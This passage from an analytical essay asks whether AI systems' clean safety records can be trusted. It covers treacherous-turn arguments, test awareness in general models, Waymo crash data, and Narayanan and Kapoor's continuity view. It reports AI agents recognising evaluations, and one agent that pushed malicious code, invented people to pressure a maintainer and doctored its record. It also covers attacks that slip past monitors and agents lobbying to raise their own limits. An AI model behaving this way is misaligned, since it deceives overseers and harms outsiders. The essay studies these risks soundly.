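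Testing for longer lowers *q* only if a bad system sometimes mistakes a test for real use. Suppose that it misbehaves in 1% of the trials it mistakes for real use. If it can't recognise a test, she needs about 460 trials to bring *q* down to 1%. If it recognises 99.9% of tests and behaves well in those, she needs about 460,000. If it has learned to recognise a telltale sign that all her tests share, no number of trials is enough.

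Testing also changes which bad systems are left. Suppose the 10% consists of 5% careless systems, which keep a clean record 1% of the time, and 5% careful ones, which keep one 99% of the time. After a clean record, the probability that a system is bad and careless is about 0.05%, but the probability that it is bad and careful is still 5.2%. The tests are useful because they catch nearly all the careless systems, but a bad system that passes is about a hundred times more likely to be careful than careless.

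A failed test is still very informative, because in this example a good system never fails. Even in the last row, the system is probably fine, but the assessor can't use its record to become much more confident of that.

### Two forms of treacherous turn

Bostrom's "treacherous turn", the mechanism behind his story of a misleading safety trend, comes in two forms that people often run together.

An AI might cooperate while it is weak to hide its real goal from people who could still stop it. Bostrom warns that deception could also take less familiar forms. An AI whose goal doesn't require its own survival might deliberately malfunction in a way that reassures the engineers who study the wreckage. They would think they had learned something important and trust their next system more. If they gave that system a similar goal, the malfunction would have served the first AI's goal.

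In the other form, the AI has nothing to hide at first. Bostrom imagines one whose goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. For a long time the best method it can find is being helpful and making money, and it gets better at both. Then it becomes capable enough to see that implanting electrodes in the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more reliably. Its earlier good behaviour was sincere, but it depended on the AI not having found this alternative.

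A narrow system could easily show this second form. The simulated highway agents that learned to block the slip road already did so on a small scale. A trading agent could make money legitimately for years and then, after an upgrade, find a profitable way to manipulate prices. It wouldn't need any model of its operators to do this. The remedy is to retest the system whenever it becomes more capable.

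Deliberate concealment requires much more. The system has to represent its overseers, predict that they would object, and value something it can get only after they relax their oversight. A trading agent whose only input is prices and that is scored at the end of each day does none of these things. At most, it could plausibly learn to behave differently when a certain signal is present, as the Volkswagen cars did. That would be enough to make its safety record unreliable, but it falls well short of a plan to wait until nobody can stop it.

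A negotiating agent that remembers its clients for years and is rewarded for results has most of what it would need to conceal things from its overseers. Whether it would have a reason to do so depends on what its training reinforced.

### What general models have done

The current evidence comes from general AI models. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, reported that a version of OpenAI's o3 model became more likely to notice tests as its training went on. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) return to this result in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*. The tests checked whether the model would do things like falsify a log. Over one stretch of training, the share of responses in which the model wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training was meant to make the model more capable and didn't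 include any tests of that kind.

In one experiment, the researchers told the model that a high score would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to do badly on purpose. Its references to being evaluated increased over training. When they told it instead that a low score would block deployment, these references did not increase. The model seems to have thought about the test mainly when the consequences of its score gave it a reason to.

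The model did not reliably behave better when it noticed the test, and its rate of misbehaviour stayed high in many of the tests. In the log test, which pushed the model hard towards a goal, it misbehaved 95.2% of the time at the end of this stretch of training, but 0.7% of the time in the version OpenAI released. Over the same period, written reasoning about grading and oversight fell from 54.9% of responses to 2.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya can't yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing such thoughts down, so they don't know *q* in the table despite the nearly clean record.

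In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published an *Incident Report* on a cybersecurity exercise it had run 122 times with seven models. It reported that in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to pressure the volunteer who maintained it. When someone publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

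AISI had switched off some of the models' safety filters and deliberately allowed internet access, so the conditions weren't ordinary. The agent was managing a stranger's suspicions, not AISI's, and nobody knows how well it understood that the stranger was real. The incident shows the agent acting strategically toward a human reviewer, but it isn't clear evidence that it did so toward its own operators.

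The follow-up is more relevant to safety records. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) put eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Anthropic's later models did so in 1% of runs or fewer, and Opus 5.5 never did. The researchers say they can't confidently credit the improvement to better-behaved models, because the later models were also much more likely to suspect that their behaviour was being tested. Mythos 5 suspected this in only 2% of runs.

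A system can also behave worse because it expects a test. Mythos 5 often claimed that the people it was attacking were simulated, and Järviniemi and colleagues judged many of its reasons to be plainly invalid. One was that the computer's clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. A system that mistakes the real world for a simulation may do damage it would otherwise have avoided, so assessors can't assume that a system will always look safer in tests than it is.

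These findings have limited bearing on narrow systems. The models were trained on vast amounts of human writing, including much about AI, testing and oversight, and they could write programs and send messages. A trading agent trained on prices has no such material in its training data. The results show that awareness of tests can grow without anyone training for it, but they don't show how often it would appear in a narrow system. They would apply more directly if a fund gave a general model a trading account, because the model's training would already have covered what a risk manager is.

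### Danaher's objection

If good behaviour might always be an act, it may seem that no amount of it could count in an AI's favour. In *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, the legal scholar John Danaher (2015) compares Bostrom's argument to sceptical theism, a position in the philosophy of religion. Some philosophers argue that God probably doesn't exist because the world contains suffering that seems to serve no purpose, such as that of a deer that dies unseen in a forest fire. Sceptical theists reply that God may have a reason we can't grasp, so we can't infer that the suffering is pointless just because it seems so.

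The usual objection is that this reply proves too much. Danaher describes someone who finds a badly injured child tied to a tree. If seemingly pointless suffering might always serve some greater good, she cannot know whether she should help.

According to the treacherous turn argument, engineers can't infer that an AI is safe from its good behavior in repeated tests, because a sufficiently clever AI would behave well even if it were unsafe. It might also hide how clever it is. By this reasoning, a self-driving car might already be waiting to misbehave until people let it onto the roads. Danaher compares this to David Hume's argument that past sunrises don't prove the sun will rise tomorrow, which people sensibly ignore in daily life. But he points out that the treacherous turn, unlike Hume's argument, casts doubt only on inferences about AI.

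Danaher sees two opposite conclusions to draw from this and doesn't choose between them. The treacherous turn may lead to absurd beliefs, in which case people should go back to relying on careful testing. Or Bostrom may be right about what such an AI could do, in which case people should be even more worried than he is and stop all AI research.

The objection is sound against anyone who sets *q* close to 100% for every AI system without giving a reason. Such a person can never learn anything from good behaviour, and their view can't be tested. If a critic of premise 3 answers every clean record with "it might be pretending", a defender is entitled to ask how that particular system could know there was anything to pretend about.

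### Where the doubt stops

Doubt about a clean record is reasonable to the extent that the system could tell when it was being observed and would benefit from acting differently at those times. For example, a health inspector has reason to doubt a restaurant that is spotless on the day of an announced visit. The owner knew about the visit and had a reason to clean, so the inspector comes back unannounced. Her doubt is more limited than Humean scepticism, which extends even to whether the sun will rise tomorrow, although the sun cannot respond to being observed.

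An autopilot's inputs, such as altitude and speed, are the same whether or not an inspector is on board, so its *q* is low and its record counts in full. Danaher's self-driving car is a harder case, because it has more sensors than the Volkswagens that detected their test. But engineers can list the car's inputs, check whether any of them differ between tests and ordinary driving, and measure how it drives on public roads. A fund can also feed its trading agent live prices without telling it whether its orders are reaching the exchange. At first the agent can't tell practice from real trading, so its good behaviour in practice is strong evidence. But practice orders don't move prices, and an agent trading in large amounts could eventually notice.

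The first reply to Danaher works well for most narrow systems, because engineers can often tell what such a system can detect from its inputs and training. It works much less well for a general model, because the model's inputs are text about practically anything, and it might recognise any test of whether it can recognise tests.

Another reply is that there is evidence besides behaviour. Suppose researchers develop a probe, a tool that searches a system's internal calculations for signs of deception. It flags 80% of bad systems and wrongly flags 5% of good ones (these figures are also invented). If a system still has a 9.9% probability of being bad after a clean record, a negative probe result lowers that to about 2.3%. Although the probe is fairly unreliable, it lowers the probability far more than the record did, because its result doesn't depend on the system expecting nobody to look.

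But that independence is an assumption too. Danaher quotes Bostrom's suggestion that a clever enough AI would realise that people might be watching its internal workings and would adjust its thinking accordingly. Researchers who train a system until the probe stops flagging it may teach it to avoid the probe. Schoen and Nitishinskaya warn of this problem and want to validate their detection methods now, while models still write down much of their reasoning about tests.

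Written reasoning is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the system produces it. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of a separate incident, in which an automated monitor would probably have missed an attack by Mythos 5 because the model's faulty reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. Asking the system directly is no more reliable. In one experiment by Järviniemi and colleagues, six of the seven models often continued an attack in circumstances where, when asked, they answered that it would harm real people.

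Bostrom's worry that a system might hide its thoughts is far-fetched for one trained only on prices, since nothing has taught it that anyone could inspect its calculations. Researchers may still be unable to interpret those calculations, just as nobody can find the part of KataGo that misjudges rings of stones. But further research is more likely to solve that problem than the problem of a system deceiving its overseers.

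Formal limits, such as a cap on a trading agent's orders, don't depend on the agent's disposition, so nobody has to estimate *q*. AISI likewise concluded from its incident that "good containment should not depend on the model choosing not to test its boundaries". Carlsmith argues that systems that don't seek power can do a lot of harm, but only as much as their existing power allows, and they don't resist when people intervene. He notes that computer viruses, which are built to spread, are closer to power-seeking systems than nuclear accidents are, but even viruses don't plan against the people removing them.

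Such limits are less reliable when a system is strategically competent, because someone usually has the authority to change them. A trading agent that can only send orders cannot change the $5 million limit on its losses. But a negotiating agent with a spending cap can write to the client who set it, explain that an excellent offer expires tonight and ask for more. The client may have good reasons to agree, and after a year of excellent deals she probably will. It would be much harder for the agent to get the cap raised if only a second person could raise it, and that person checked the offer independently and never read the agent's messages.

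## The case for keeping the old reference class

The best-developed case for keeping the old reference class starts from AI's dependence on people. A negotiating agent, for example, gets a higher spending cap only if a person grants it. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to resemble electricity and the internet, which changed societies enormously, but over decades. If they are right, superhuman narrow systems belong with past automation because people will control both in much the same way.

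Narayanan and Kapoor present this as a worldview and don't try to answer every objection. They also exclude military AI, because it involves classified capabilities and would need a deeper analysis. Their essay therefore can't be cited to defend premise 3 for autonomous weapons, which are narrow systems that people deliberately give the power to kill.

### Power and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely, but they think the danger lies in power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They therefore concentrate on keeping AI systems from acquiring power. Many people who worry about superintelligence concentrate instead on giving it the right goals, because they doubt that anyone can keep a capable enough system from acquiring power.

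This distinction works well for some systems. A fund that gives a trading program $5 million and no ability to borrow can lose no more than that, whether the program follows a simple rule or is the best trader in the world. For the fund's own losses, extra capability therefore doesn't meet the second condition of the three-part test.

In other systems, how much a permission lets the system do depends on how capable it is. For example, two network-security agents may have permission to run the same commands, but the more skilled one can reach more computers with them.

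A capable system might also persuade someone to give it more power. Narayanan and Kapoor recognise that this matters, since they call the control problem much more tractable "especially if superhuman persuasion turns out to be an unfounded concern".

### Predictions about persuasion and forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor think there are few real-world tasks in which AI can outdo people as it does in chess. They believe people already perform close to the limit of what is possible in persuasion and forecasting. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

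In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested AI against several kinds of skilled persuader. In one experiment, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated their agreement again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics and had paid time to research them. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

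In the last experiment, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with an AI or with a professional from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. The professionals increased the average donation by 6.6 pence and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These results don't meet the exact terms of the prediction. People lose nothing by changing an opinion in a survey, and Narayanan and Kapoor had already dismissed an earlier test in which people could give up a £20 bonus, because people often give to charity voluntarily. A test with a £1 bonus is even weaker evidence. The human persuaders also worked alone, although Narayanan and Kapoor are most confident in their prediction about teams. So the persuasion prediction has neither failed nor passed a test.

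The results do count against the reasoning behind it. If trained humans were already near the limit of persuasion, AI couldn't have beaten world-class debaters by so much, at least at changing opinions. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider human slowness irrelevant to most tasks. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, it seems to have been the debaters' main handicap, because AI only tied with them when it had to write messages of human length at human speed, and by then the debaters had had extra coaching.

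The prediction is also narrower than the safety argument requires. A negotiating agent can get its spending cap raised by convincing its client that a higher cap is good for her, without persuading her to act against her own interests. That is a change of belief, and AI was better than the debaters at changing beliefs. Still, a risk manager who has to follow written rules should be harder to persuade than a stranger in a paid survey. AI's effect on opinion also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months among the people who answered again. This is somewhat reassuring about elections, but less so about the negotiating agent, because the client only has to stay convinced until she raises the cap.

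The forecasting prediction is easier to misjudge. The prediction is that AI will not clearly outperform trained people, particularly teams with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. An AI system could beat the average tournament entrant, or excel at questions about sport and share prices, without refuting it. That would require a contest on geopolitical questions in which AI systems clearly beat expert teams. If the experts won, the result would support the prediction only for the AI systems that took part.

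Even if the forecasting prediction holds, it doesn't make premise 3 true. It would mean that nobody can build a superhuman forecaster of elections, so the dispute would no longer include that kind of system. But the superhuman systems people can build might still be unsafe.

### Safeguards designed against errors

Second, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that engineers already know many ways to control software and can apply them to AI. A fail-safe puts a system into a safe state when it malfunctions. A circuit breaker stops the system when some measurement crosses a threshold. Under the principle of least privilege, a system gets access only to what its task requires. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a certain property.

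But engineers designed some safeguards to catch errors, which occur regardless of where the safeguards are weak. Suppose that two independent checks each miss 1% of harmful actions (an invented figure). A random fault gets past both once in 10,000 times. If an agent trains in a simulator that includes both checks and tries 10,000 different harmful actions, it has a 63% chance of finding one that gets through. If that action scores well, training will make the agent repeat it. The 1-in-10,000 rate then no longer applies, even though the checks haven't changed, because the agent no longer produces harmful actions at random.

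How well a safeguard carries over depends on whether it relies on harmful actions being accidental:

| Safeguard | How it works against errors | How it works against search |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-safe | Detects a malfunction and stops the system | Poorly, because a system carrying out a harmful plan may be working exactly as trained |
| Duplicate checks | Rarely miss the same fault | Less well, because training can find actions that both miss |
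| Circuit breaker | Stops a runaway process at a threshold | Partly, because a plan may do harm without crossing the threshold |
| Least privilege | Limits what a faulty program can reach | Well, if no combination of the permitted actions is dangerous |
| Verification | Rules out a specific fault | Fully, for the property that the proof covers |

Verification carries over best because a proof covers every input, whether the input arose by chance or after a long search. Engineers can't yet verify a whole learned trading agent, but they may be able to verify the short program that enforces its order limit.

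Defenders of continuity can also point out that some old safeguards are meant to stop deliberate wrongdoing. Banks limit what each employee can do because some employees embezzle, and companies restrict access to their networks because hackers look for ways in. Thieves and hackers carry out open-ended searches, so these safeguards have a record against search as well as error. For these safeguards, search by itself doesn't meet the first condition of the three-part test. A superhuman searcher might still find gaps that people have missed, but a company can investigate this by having the system attack a copy of the safeguards before relying on them.

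### Services bounded by their task

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer K. Eric Drexler gives another reason to expect highly capable systems to stay controllable. He argues that AI systems are products that perform services, and he objects to picturing advanced AI as a mind with its own goals. In his view, a large enough collection of services could do everything people want from a general AI, including developing new services. Language translation is his example of a service that could be safe even if it became superhuman.

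Drexler argues that optimizing a system strongly for one task can restrict what else it does. A racing bicycle has no luggage rack because the rack would slow it down, and a system under pressure to translate well with limited resources has little room for unrelated abilities. Aguirre warns of the opposite, that pushing one kind of capability very hard tends to increase the others. Drexler also thinks a bounded system can have broad knowledge. A translator may need to know a lot about the world, but it can use all of that knowledge to translate.

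But optimization removes only abilities that don't help with the task. Manipulating readers doesn't make a translation more accurate, so training does nothing to preserve that skill in a translator. A negotiating agent gets better results by influencing people, so stronger optimization may increase the ability that causes concern.

Drexler recognises this problem in systems that give advice. If developers score a system on its clients' results, it can improve its score by manipulating the clients' decisions. He suggests scoring the advice on how well it works when somebody acts on it. A financial adviser who earned a bonus for accurate forecasts, whether or not clients invested, would have less reason to exaggerate. But he adds that competition may still favour systems that produce "perversely appealing messages", since a company may earn more from advice that clients like.

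His argument therefore supports premise 3 for systems that their developers have kept within a task. He doesn't claim that systems stay within a task automatically. He describes systems driven by reinforcement learning as still potentially dangerous, and calls for more study of how to prevent collections of services from behaving like agents. He expected general AI agents to offer no compelling value over separate services, yet companies now sell general models as agents.

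### Trust in stages

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a system has to work well in minor roles before people trust it with important decisions. A hospital tool from the software company Epic shows why this is useful. The tool predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and seemed accurate in the company's internal tests. In hospitals, it missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had prescribed antibiotics, which are used to treat sepsis, so in the tests it was partly detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. Real use revealed a fault that testing had missed, and a hospital that tried the tool on one ward first could have found it while few patients were at risk.

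But some failures don't appear in a minor role. Suppose it costs a trading agent $200,000 to push a share's price up by 1% for long enough to sell its shares at the higher price (again, the figures are invented). This pays only if the agent holds more than $20 million of the shares. A cautious fund starts the agent with $1 million and doubles the amount after every month without a problem:

| Month | Agent's holding | Profit from manipulating the price |
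|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1 million | −$190,000 |
| 3 | $4 million | −$160,000 |
| 5 | $16 million | −$40,000 |
| 6 | $32 million | $120,000 |

The first five months are a fair test of whether the agent trades well, but they don't show whether it would manipulate prices if doing so were profitable. Upgrading the agent can have the same effect as giving it more money. The simulated highway agents, for example, began blocking the slip road only when their networks were large enough.

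Increasing the fund in stages still helps in this example. The manipulation first pays when the agent holds $32 million, and the profit is small. If the fund had gone straight from $1 million to $1 billion, the first manipulation would have earned $9.8 million. Small steps can't prevent a failure that starts above a threshold, but they make the first failure likely to happen just above it, when people can still absorb the damage.

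Staged adoption helps only if somebody notices the failure and holds it against the system. In this example, the fund profits and other traders bear the loss. Narayanan and Kapoor identify the same weakness when they compare transport with social media. After a car crash, people can usually tell whether the product failed, and the company's reputation suffers at once. Researchers still disagree about how much harm social media feeds have done, and competition pushed companies to rely on them more. Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. Staged adoption is therefore a much better filter for a self-driving car than for a pricing program that learns to overcharge without anyone noticing.

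Narayanan and Kapoor also expect risks to come mainly from deployment rather than development. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 are a counterexample, because OpenAI was still testing them. Developers therefore can't assume that an unreleased system is harmless.

### Learned driving

Self-driving cars are the best intermediate case between old automation and superhuman learned systems. With cars already on public roads, their developers have moved from mostly hand-written driving rules towards learned behaviour. Published crash comparisons cover more driverless miles for Waymo than for any other developer.

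The latest peer-reviewed comparison, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles driven without a human driver through January 2025. It compares Waymo's crash rates with those of human drivers in the same types of vehicle, on the same types of road, and in the same places. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent for Waymo, and none of the eleven crash types was significantly more common. Waymo puts the overall reduction in injury crashes at 79%, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

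Those results come from Waymo's own analysis, so an outside check is valuable. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) provide one in *Rise of the machines*, a preprint from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). They read the description of every reported crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police about it. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes that met this standard, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers.

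| Source | Driverless miles | Human drivers compared | Fewer injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Same urban areas, without freeways | 81% |
| *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* | 56.7 million, to January 2025 | Same places, road types and vehicle types | 79% |
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Same cities, adjusted for where Waymo drives most | 82% |

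These comparisons cover many of the same miles, and all depend on mileage figures from Waymo. But insurance claims show a similar pattern. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population, and 90% fewer than people driving new cars with modern safety technology.

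There are several reasons not to read too much into the figures:

- **Other drivers.** The human average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. Beating it doesn't make a car better than the best human drivers, so the comparisons don't show that Waymo is superhuman in the sense that premise 3 requires.
- **Empty cars.** In nearly half of the 64 crashes, the Waymo car had nobody in it to injure.
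- **Different places.** Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher, based on two crashes.
- **Other companies.** Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. As IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, companies must report crashes but not miles, so nobody outside can calculate the other companies' crash rates.

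The figures are also much stronger evidence about ordinary crashes than about rare disasters. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal Waymo crashes in their 50 million miles. At the human rate in their data, human drivers would average about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance and would have none about one time in three. A fault that affected every car after the same software update would be rarer still, and counting separate crashes is a poor way to estimate its probability.

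Still, this is good evidence that learned behaviour doesn't by itself end automation's record of safety. If training a system made it unsafe in a way engineers couldn't control, it would be hard to explain why Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers in most of these cities. The crash figures are for the whole vehicle, including any code its engineers wrote by hand and the staff who can assist it remotely, so we can't tell from them how much of the safety comes from learning. But premise 3 is likewise about systems as people use them, with their safeguards.

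But driving is a favourable case. Harm from one car is usually limited to a single street, other road users rarely try to trick it, and people notice crashes. Waymo also built its own safety record, starting with 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020, rather than relying on that of cruise control. Its success therefore supports staged adoption more than it supports applying an old system's record to a new one.

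### The charge that "AI is different" can't lose

In 2026, defenders of continuity raised the more general complaint that critics can dismiss any reassuring precedent by saying AI is different. If past technologies stayed under control, critics can reply that superintelligence is outside the sample. If institutions have stopped dangerous projects before, critics can reply that a clever enough system will get around them. Because nobody has specified the future system in detail, critics can give it whatever property supports their argument. No observation of present AI could count against a claim made this way, which may be why people who know the same facts give probabilities of disaster as far apart as 1% and 50%.

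The second part of the complaint is that experts can't always settle questions even about past events. Historians still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists about how much the internet has added to economic output, although both can study what happened. People should therefore be wary of anyone who deduces the behaviour of an unprecedented system from the concept of intelligence.

One reply is that history can't settle every question. The spread of earlier technologies is a reasonable guide to how quickly businesses will adopt AI. But electricity and television's failure to replace all human thinking is weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI has a much clearer way to do it. When asking whether AI could disempower people, there may be no good alternative to reasoning about mechanisms, and everyone should treat their conclusions as tentative.

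The complaint and the reply are compatible. The complaint applies to critics who say only that AI is different, just as Danaher's objection applies to people who answer every good test result with "it might be pretending". But a mechanism can make a historical comparison irrelevant, as the reply argues and as happened with the Tacoma Narrows bridge. The complaint about distant deductions is weaker against claims about narrow systems, because researchers can already build and test many of these systems.

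Defenders of the old reference class can be evasive too. Someone who believes that AI is a normal technology can blame each accident on bad design, each attack on careless testing and each near miss on rules that institutions will soon improve. No accident short of a catastrophe would then count against that view. Narayanan and Kapoor do better by making predictions that could turn out wrong, although the tests of persuasion so far don't quite match their prediction about it.

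### Claims that could turn out wrong

To avoid the charge of evasion, a critic has to name the feature that makes the new system different, explain how it leads to harm or defeats a safeguard, and say what observation would show the claim to be mistaken. For a narrow system, all of this is possible:

| Feature | How it would break the link | What would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended search | A stronger trading agent finds profitable manipulation that weaker ones missed | Much larger agents with the same score, in a simulator where manipulation pays, keep trading honestly |
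| Adaptivity | Pricing programs that compete in tests learn to overcharge in use | Programs that keep learning for long periods with new partners still set competitive prices |
| Speed | A network-security agent does its damage before any limit acts | Automatic limits stop every harmful sequence that testers deliberately introduce |
| Strategic competence | A negotiating agent behaves better when it detects a test | Its behaviour stays the same when testers add or remove every clue they can think of |

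None of these observations would prove that a system is safe, because a simulator may leave out the manipulation that matters and testers may overlook a clue. But each would give the critic a reason to lower her estimate of the risk, and if none of them would lead her to lower it, her claim is unfalsifiable.

A defender of the old reference class should likewise name the shared safeguard that makes the old record relevant and say what would show that it has stopped working. For example, someone who expects trading halts to contain a learned agent as they contained older programs should change her mind if the agent seriously damages a simulated market without triggering a halt.
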